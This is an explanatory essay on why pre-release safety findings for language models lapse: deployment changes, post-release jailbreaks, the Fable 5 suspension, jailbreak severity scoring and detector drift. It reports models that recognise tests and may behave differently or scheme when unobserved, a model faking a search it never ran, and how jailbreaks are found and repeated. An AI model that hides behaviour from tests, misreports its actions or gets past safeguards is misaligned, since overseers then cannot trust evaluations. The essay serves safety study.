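# Why safety findings made before an AI system's release go out of date

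## What a pre-release safety finding claims and what it rests on

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before they release it to the public. A safety finding is a conclusion reached from these tests under stated conditions, such as "this model cannot do that" or "this safeguard holds". Safety findings are a main source of assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But most of the testing ends at release, and the system then stays in service for months while its users, its software and its attackers' methods change. The old evidence therefore gives less and less support to claims about the system now in use, a process called assurance decay.

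### From training to release

Developers usually test a model before release and report the results, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes those tests in some 200 pages. Both names refer to the same set of weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model responds. The two differ in their safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model giving harmful help, such as trained refusal or a separate filter. Fable 5.1 has more safeguards and is open to everyone, while direct access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted users.

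Capability tests measure what the model can do without restrictions. Anthropic ran some of them on a "helpful-only" version that lacked safeguards and on several snapshots saved during training, then compared the results with thresholds it had set in advance. It judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the few specialists needed to make a novel one.

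Once a developer concludes that a model could give dangerous help, safety depends on the model's safeguards, so testers try to get past them. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak, and they did not get a complete working exploit for a known software flaw from Fable 5.1 alone on any of their tasks.

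The results go into a written report, and the developer decides whether to release the model. A finding that the model has dangerous capabilities need not stop the release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 although, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Before the release, OpenAI strengthened its protections, tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and ran new automated attacks. For the most capable models, then, the decision depends less on the claim that the model can't do something dangerous and more on the claim that its safeguards will hold, which is a prediction about what outsiders will manage to do.

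### A claim with conditions

Aviation and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies on the subject and found that AI safety cases most often rest on conditional claims. One of their examples calls a system safe when it takes only text, from internal sources, and only authorised employees use it. A general version looks like this:

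P(failure | M, S, T, D, A) < b

A pre-release safety finding claims that the probability of a failure is below a bound b, given model version M, safeguards S, tools T, a mix of inputs D and the attacks A known at the time. The model is only one of these five conditions. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) count prompts, memory stores, tool connections and even human operators as parts of the system, because the same text can be harmless in a chatbot and dangerous in a program that can write to a database.

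Published safety results depend on the test conditions, even when the headline figure omits them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for the model, against 59% for its predecessor, on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's answers to harmful requests without the real-time filters that the company uses in production, and with a "near-final" version of the standing instructions that the model gets on the company's website. Capability scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. On a test of browser exploits with 16 graded steps, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to continue after it had stopped early.

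A hypothetical finding shows why each term matters. Suppose a company releases a customer-service assistant on March 1 and reports: "Version 4.0, with filter F2 and access only to our help pages, gives harmful instructions in fewer than 0.1% of conversations like those our customers had in February, and no jailbreak known today works on it."

| Condition on March 1 | Later change | What the finding no longer covers |
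|---|---|---|
| Model version 4.0 | In May the company switches to version 4.1 | How often the new weights fail |
| Filter F2 | In June engineers loosen the filter because it blocks harmless questions | Harmful answers that F2 would have caught |
| Help pages only | In July the assistant gains access to customers' email | Anything it does in a mailbox |
| February's conversations | In August a school buys the assistant for its pupils | Requests from teenagers |
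| Jailbreaks known on March 1 | In September a researcher publishes a new one | Anyone who uses the new method |

After these changes, the March report still accurately describes the assistant as it was in March, but it is no longer evidence about the assistant people are using in October. Customers may have no way to notice this. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* audited the public documentation of 13 providers and found none that let a reader trace a published safety evaluation to the system in service. A model name can also mislead by staying the same when the model changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) quotes Google's documentation for a name that always points to the latest stable version.

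### Lapsed findings and wrong ones

A safety finding can go out of date because the system changes, because its surroundings change, or because people learn something new about an unchanged system. In the invented case, the company changed the system three times, by switching to a new model, loosening the filter and connecting the assistant to email. At the school, the assistant stayed the same but its surroundings changed, so the February conversations no longer resembled the real ones. The weakness behind the September jailbreak was already there on March 1, and somebody learned of it later.

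Lee and colleagues give reasons why AI test evidence is short-lived, and these fit this division well. Suppliers update models without telling the firms that build on them. Prompts and workflows shape behaviour, so a new context brings new risks. Some capabilities are discovered only after training or deployment. Yet at most 10% of the studies they reviewed tied safety claims to monitoring in operation, where any of these changes would show up.

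A finding can also be wrong from the start, even when all five conditions hold, because the test measured the failure rate badly and the true rate is above the bound. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a case at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. One fault was using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that this would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but after release they measured 35.2. Most of the 21-fold error seems to have come from differences between the test environment and the live one.

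Another source of error is that a model may recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests and 5.38% of those from real conversations. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, though the model never mentioned it.

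A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the safety claim allows 10%. If the gap is minus 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test. They also prove that an average score over both settings cannot reveal the gap. A model that always behaves well in tests and never outside them has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both. Even when there is a gap, a finding that a model can do something still holds for the conditions in which it did it. The gap weakens estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, and it most undermines claims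 that set a limit on behaviour a model might suppress when it suspects a test, such as deception.

Researchers have not settled how large the gap usually is. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which covert behaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed a model's stated suspicions and saw at most small effects on its answers. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found effects that differed between models in size and even direction. The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence about how they behave when they do. More realistic tests would help, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute,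 notes that many of the risks in question arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so the task itself may reveal that it is a test.

Repeating a sound test after a change will show whether an earlier finding has lapsed. But if the finding was wrong from the start because the model detected that it was being tested, repeating the test will produce the same wrong answer.

### What a clean test shows

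Suppose a sound test finds no failures in n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, which is about 3/n.

So 3,000 clean trials allow a failure rate of up to 0.1%. A service that handles a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still be consistent with that result. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test does not show whether it is. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million would take 30 million clean conversations.

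A model that meant to misbehave could exploit this by acting too rarely for any test to detect. To check whether its models can do this, Anthropic instructed them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In the settings where Mythos 5.1 had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. By the same rule, its rate there was below about 0.075%, so it failed the task. When the prompt supplied randomness or a working procedure, it did act, but less than 1% of the time.

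This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent draws from the same mix of inputs that the system will meet in use. Ordinary customers come close enough to this for the bound to be useful, but attackers don't, because they choose their inputs. Natanzi and Tang describe an adversary who submits many queries and improves them based on the responses, so each attempt depends on the ones before. Attackers also don't care about the average failure rate. Even if only one input in a billion works, someone who finds it can send it every time and share it with others.

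This is why the 6,500 requests from Trajectory Labs do not establish a failure rate below 0.05%, even though the formula would give that figure. The test shows only that one skilled team did not find a universal jailbreak in 74 hours. It would be more honest to count teams than requests. Three outside groups attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, none got a working exploit from that model alone. If we treat these as three independent trials, which is generous, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next comparable team succeeds. Attack tests do not give the kind of bound that a sample of ordinary traffic gives, but they are still worth running because they find holes that developers can close and show roughly how much effort a break requires.

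### Frozen models and models that learn

A model whose weights never change can still become less safe, because freezing the weights fixes only M in the formula. New users make new requests, engineers connect new tools, and attackers learn. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically swung more within a single model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions account for some unknown part of the swing within a deployment. A model's own output can also become part of its surroundings. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood's interpretation is that a trait that had first appeared only in isolated cases spread during deployment, and that a test before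 release might never have revealed it.

Freezing at least ensures that testers and users use a model with the same weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes current practice as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. An evaluation stays valid until the next version, when testers evaluate again. Continual learning, in which a model's weights update while it serves users, removes the freeze. The essay gives the hypothetical example of CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from every suggestion that users accept or reject. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users push back when it refuses, most of them for legitimate reasons, and it gradually learns to refuse less. Nobody has attacked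 it, and no release date marks when the old findings stopped applying. Constant testing only partly solves the problem, because the model also learns from the tests and may just get better at passing them.

The essay dates from January 2026, when continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models. It excludes memory features because a chatbot's weights do not change when it looks up a user's name. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues instead count memory, and learning from the text of a conversation, as forms of continual learning already in wide use, and they argue that evaluators wrongly treat such systems as frozen. Their definition is more useful for safety findings, which concern behaviour, because a stored memory can change behaviour as surely as new weights can. The Oxford essay's distinction between memory and weights matters more for repair, because an operator can delete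 a bad document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad behaviour from the weights.

Developers currently apply safety training last, before a model's release, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that safety training loses the advantage of coming last if the model keeps learning. Learning after release also makes failures harder to trace. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that adapt in use, warns that a fault introduced by an update can look like an ordinary limitation of the model unless the operator has recorded which model snapshot, add-on weights, instructions and safety filter were active when the fault occurred.

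## Attacks discovered after release

A developer has less control over the set of known attacks than over the other four conditions on a safety finding. The developer decides when to change the model, its filters or its tools, but anyone with an account can look for a new jailbreak.

### More people and more attempts

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, show roughly how much work goes into a claim that a safeguard holds. Anthropic's June 9 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that more than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, produced no universal jailbreak. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*, citing the model's system card, reports that those hours included about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a single, fairly simple task. A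 private bounty drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak. Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days of work, but with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind an earlier version of Fable's safeguards.

A thousand hours is a serious test, but users of a popular product match it very quickly. If 10,000 users each spend six minutes trying to get past a filter, they have put in as much time as the bounty's testers. Most of them are less skilled than paid testers and many try the same things, so they will find less in that time than paid testers would. But some are just as skilled, and there are more of them than any developer can hire.

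Suppose each skilled team has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a few weeks. If n teams work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^n, which is 6% for three teams before release, 64% for 50 teams after release, and 98% for 200. Three teams will therefore usually find no universal jailbreak in a safeguard that 200 teams would almost certainly break. Attackers also benefit from having more time. Anthropic concluded from its work with US and UK government testers that sustained testing reveals more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation does.

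An attack may take one team weeks to find, but a person who reads about it can repeat it in minutes. The risk then depends on how many people learn the method and how long it keeps working. The original test measured how hard an attack was to find, which no longer matters to people who have the method.

### The AI Security Institute's stress tests

Much of the public evidence on how hard such attacks are to find comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on leading models. The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models that had no safeguards.

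If every safeguard breaks eventually, testing whether one breaks reveals little. The institute instead measured the effort or calendar time testers need to find a first working jailbreak of a given kind, which this reference calls time to first break. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later, about 40 times as long.

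The 10 minutes went into finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the 7 hours went into developing a new jailbreak. The gap therefore reflects both better safeguards and the fact that someone had already discovered the earlier model's weakness. The 10-minute figure is perhaps most useful as a measure of how little time an attack takes once a weakness has been published.

Results also differ between kinds of misuse. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's attack team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking a single model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have built extra filters for a narrow set of biological requests, and these filters don't block other kinds of misuse. The institute adds that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, because a strict filter annoys fewer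 people. Times also varied between developers, from around 30 minutes for some companies' latest models to around 5 hours for others. A finding that a model resisted experts for hours should therefore specify the kind of misuse tested. If the testers only asked about biology, the finding doesn't support claims about fraud or hacking.

The institute tested whether more capable models are better at resisting misuse, using data from a public attack competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its average attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result being tested for. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies saw a slight positive trend in the same data but attributed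 most of the progress to the money and effort that companies had spent on safeguards. More capable models can even be easier to attack if the weaker model that monitors them cannot follow the conversation. A developer that releases a smarter model therefore can't assume that the old safeguard findings apply to it.

The institute's later results do not form a consistent series with the 2025 figures. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the institute's team had bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. In June the team tested the launch version of Fable 5. According to SC Media, it developed a jailbreak for single questions about software flaws within a few hours. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to multi-step harmful actions, but it did not complete a long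 attack from start to finish. The institute warned that it had limited time and had to adapt its methods, so these times cannot be used to rank Fable 5 or compare it with other models the institute tested.

Hours of expert effort are a rough measure, as Davies admitted, because they depend on the expert. FAR.AI, a research organisation, instead tried to estimate the effort in dollars, testing four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That is a large improvement on 10 minutes with a public method, but $14,000 is not much for a criminal group, and the figure shows only how far FAR.AI searched.

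Both kinds of figure also go out of date. Davies said that over two years, the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. A safeguard that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take less time today, even if nobody has changed it.

### Repeated attempts

A single person can also get past a refusal by repeating the request. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request nine times and answer it on the tenth. A test that makes each request once will miss this, and one that repeats each request but records only "pass" or "fail" won't show how many attempts it took to get an answer.

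Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Topol sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small models and repeated every request, word for word, until the model gave a harmful answer or had held out ten times. If T is the attempt on which the first harmful answer appears, the survival function is

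S(t) = P(T > t)

or the share of requests that the model has still not answered harmfully after t attempts. The hazard, h(t) = [S(t − 1) − S(t)] / S(t − 1), is the chance that a request which has failed so far will work on the next attempt. If a request never works, the method counts it as having survived at least ten attempts and does not pretend to know what the eleventh would have done.

Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini had a survival rate of 57% after five attempts and 48% after ten. The rates were 92% and 90% for Meta's Llama 3.2, and 97% and 93% for Alibaba's Qwen3. On the 20 requests for misinformation, Qwen3's rate fell from 95% to 85%, so a tester who stopped after five attempts would have reported an attack success rate of 5%, and one who stopped after ten would have reported 15%. That is a difference of only two requests, and Topol calls the work preliminary. The models had 3 to 4 billion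 parameters, and in a separate check the AI judge that graded the answers disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases. The experiment provides little evidence about how safe today's leading models are, but it shows how much a published rate can depend on when the tester stops.

Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell as the attempts went on, probably because the easy requests succeeded early and only the hard ones remained. The model could not have learned from earlier attempts, since each one began a fresh conversation. The early success of easy requests also explains most of what researchers have found about larger numbers of attempts.

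If one request has a fixed chance p of working on each try, its chance of working at least once in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a whole set of requests with different values of p, the attack success rate after k tries is

Π_k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

where E means the average over the requests. The table applies this to three imaginary models that all score 1% on a test with one try per request.

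| Tries per request | Every request works 1% of the time | Success rates vary between requests | One request in 100 always works, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 1% |

The middle column assumes that most requests have rates near zero and a few have much higher ones, spread so that the share still refused after k tries is exactly 99/(99 + k). A one-try test gives the same result for all three models. But an attacker who keeps trying will get almost anything from the first model, and almost nothing from the last beyond what the first try gave. The last model needs a fix for a few specific requests, while the first needs a better safeguard or a limit on how often people can try.

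Real models seem to resemble the middle column most. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found, in data from jailbreaking leading models, that the chance of every try failing fell exponentially with the number of tries for each prompt. Averaged over all prompts, it fell only as a power law, which is much slower, because the average depends mostly on the hard prompts once the easy ones have worked. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law because it had too few prompts with success rates near zero.

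Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that covers both kinds of decline. When k is large,

1 − Π_k ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

Here C is a constant. The number μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe, and positive if even the safest request has some minimum chance of working. The number ν is small when many requests lie close to that safest level and large when few do. All three columns of the table are special cases. The first has μ of about 0.01 and ν = 0, the second has μ = 0 and ν = 1, and the third has μ = 0 and ν = 0. In the experiments, the failures declined slowly without an attack or with a weak one. A stronger attack on a weaker model raised μ above zero, and the failures then disappeared much faster.

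But researchers disagree about how well such formulas fit. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and argued that the change to exponential growth may come from the limited size of the datasets. Either way, successes accumulate with repeated attempts, and the easy requests succeed first. The dispute does make it risky to use a curve fitted to 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 10,000.

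On a real service, attackers pay for each attempt, and the company may notice them. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop the attack before anyone used it at scale. An attack success rate is therefore most informative when reported with the number of tries allowed. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, which allowed 400 turns, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. The two rates can be compared because the limit was the same for both models, but they don't show how often attacks would succeed with 4,000 turns.

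### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's first three weeks in public show what can happen when someone finds a new attack and nobody has agreed how serious it is. As with the later 5.1 versions, Fable 5 was the public counterpart of Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic had tuned Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, because an attack that gets slightly past the filter will reach only them and not the dangerous material beyond. When a filter triggered, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead.

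Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch announcement, it said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible and that the UK institute had already made progress towards one. Shortly after the launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

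In another case, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, used a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute to record when access ended. The first request to fail was sent at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that evening.

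The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models to get around their protections against misuse, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic said at the time that the letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

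Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reported the results of a two-week review with the government and Amazon. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart. Nearly all of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although anyone with the Amazon report could check the comparison with other models.

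Anthropic still changed the safeguard. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new filter also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained during the first release that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, had begun to return earlier, after the government approved its use by a set of US organisations on June 26. That order makes sense if the government was worried mainly about who could use the model.

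Like the one-try tests in the table, the 99% figure doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed after repeated attempts. If the other 1% is spread evenly over attempts, someone who tries 100 times has up to a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If it consists of a few odd requests, repeating an attempt doesn't help. The figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a variation on it could succeed more often.

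By June 12, a narrow claim about the filter had lapsed, because the filter was supposed to block this behaviour as a precaution and Amazon showed that it could fail. Anthropic's main finding, that nobody knew of a universal jailbreak, was still true when the model came back. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, a collapse in their strength can't explain the suspension. Anthropic had said openly that some jailbreaks would get through and was willing to accept that risk, but for two and a half weeks the government was not. The main thing that lapsed was this acceptance of a known residual risk, and it could lapse so suddenly because the company and the government had never agreed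 which jailbreaks would be tolerable.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Software security has a common scale for rating vulnerabilities, but jailbreaks had none. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's published draft covers cyberattacks and scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
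|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

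The sum of the scores determines the jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a dangerous flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible, but they may not lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

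Severity ratings, like safety findings, need a date, because capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The score can also rise over time, because a secret technique becomes easier to obtain once someone publishes it.

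Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would presumably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, yet the government responded to it by shutting off access for foreign nationals everywhere. The two sides seem to have applied different rules. A strict reader would say that any jailbreak voids the finding that a safeguard holds, while Anthropic's rule is closer to the view that a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

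Under the strict rule, nobody has to judge how dangerous an output is. The rule also counts minor jailbreaks, which can lead to worse ones. The UK institute took about two days to get from single answers to multi-step harmful actions. But the institute has broken every system it has tested, so under this rule no safeguard finding about a leading model would last long. The rule would also treat a model that a public method breaks in 10 minutes the same as one that resists experts for 7 hours. And it would penalise cautious developers, because blocking a wide band of harmless requests creates more places where someone can get past the filter without reaching anything dangerous, and each of these would count as a failure. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, said that it already had eleven jailbreaks when the Fable 5 story broke and predicted that the real number would emerge after the model's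 return. 0DIN has an interest in high counts, and a count alone doesn't show whether any of the eleven would help an attacker.

Anthropic's rule comes closer to measuring actual harm, but it is easier to misapply. Testers usually demonstrate a jailbreak on a few examples. Even if a weaker model can handle those, the technique might still work on harder ones, so someone has to try them before scoring the jailbreak as zero. The comparison with existing tools also depends on other companies. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, attackers could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If a rival's poorly protected model counts as an existing tool, jailbreaks of every other developer's models look less serious, although nobody is safer. The developer of the jailbroken model also has a strong reason to find that the gain was small, which is an argument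 for having someone else score it.

Neither rule suits every claim, because a jailbreak undermines only what the developer said. If the claim was that no input could get past the filter, a single trivial jailbreak refutes it, and the developer should not have made it. If the claim was that nobody knew of a jailbreak that gave attackers abilities they lacked, the Amazon technique did not refute it, provided Anthropic's comparison was right. Even then, the technique should have lowered confidence somewhat, because outsiders found a gap within three days of release that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not closed. A developer could shorten such disputes by stating before release which severity level would count as a failure, how many attempts its tests allowed, and who will do the scoring.

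## How long jailbreaks and jailbreak detectors keep working

Within three weeks, Anthropic had almost entirely blocked the technique that Amazon reported against Fable 5. How long an attack keeps working is separate from how long it took to find. A detector, which is a filter trained to recognise jailbreaks, also works for only a limited time, because new jailbreaks keep appearing after it is trained.

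| Clock | It starts when | It stops when | A long time is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first break | Testers begin to attack a safeguard | They find a first working jailbreak of a given kind | Good for the defender |
| Jailbreak half-life | Someone confirms that a set of jailbreaks works | Half of the set no longer works | Bad for the defender |
| Detector life | The developer stops training the detector | It misses more new jailbreaks than the developer can accept | Good for the defender |

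A claim such as "protection lasts about three months" is ambiguous. It could mean that jailbreaks stop working after three months, which is good for the defender, or that the detector does, which is a problem.

A jailbreak that keeps working for a long time can also shorten the time it takes to first break a new model. The 10-minute break that Davies described used an old public attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out the methods behind FAR.AI's cost estimates, shows how much the searcher's skill matters. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. On the two models where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as random search. Neither approach found one for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the cost estimates for those models are only minimums.

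### A detector that stops learning

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct public measurement of how long jailbreak detectors keep working. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabelled them by hand because many of the original labels were wrong. The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. The researchers drew ten of these at random for each day, half the time favouring those with the most votes, as a novice might, and half the time favouring those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might.

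They then trained a small language model to label each prompt before it reached the chatbot. They compared detectors at a fixed rate of false alarms, usually 0.1%, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks on a real service. Even at that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them.

A detector trained only on the first month of data, and not updated afterwards, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% within nine months. A developer could still truthfully report that it catches 94.5% of jailbreaks, even though the share it missed had grown more than 27-fold.

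Each week, the researchers had the current detector label that week's prompts, then trained a new version on those labels without any human checking them. Over the whole period, this detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, the same as one retrained on human labels, while a detector that was never retrained missed 4.2%. In the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining. This method works if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly, because it then learns their new features and can recognise the next variation.

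Self-labelling stopped working when the first training set was too small. With one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could no longer reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed the following shares of jailbreaks:

| Retrained | On its own labels | On human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |
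| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The detector was poor at recognising jailbreaks at first, so it mislabelled some prompts and was then trained on those wrong labels. Retraining it every two months on its own labels was no better than leaving it unchanged. At a looser false alarm rate of 1%, even weekly retraining made it slightly worse than the detector that never changed. Piet and colleagues also tried to save money by retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. Even with a full month of labelled data to start from, this gave a miss rate of 2.2%, against 2.0% with no retraining.

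These results probably make retraining look easier than it is. The 3,000 samples from the voting site contain only 76 distinct jailbreaks, each paired with many harmful requests, so a jailbreak the detector learned in March would appear again in April. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts from the same site for *Do Anything Now* and note that the site stopped updating after May 2023. Much of the later change in the data may therefore come from old jailbreaks gaining or losing popularity. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of computer-generated attack that were not in the data, the weekly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers.

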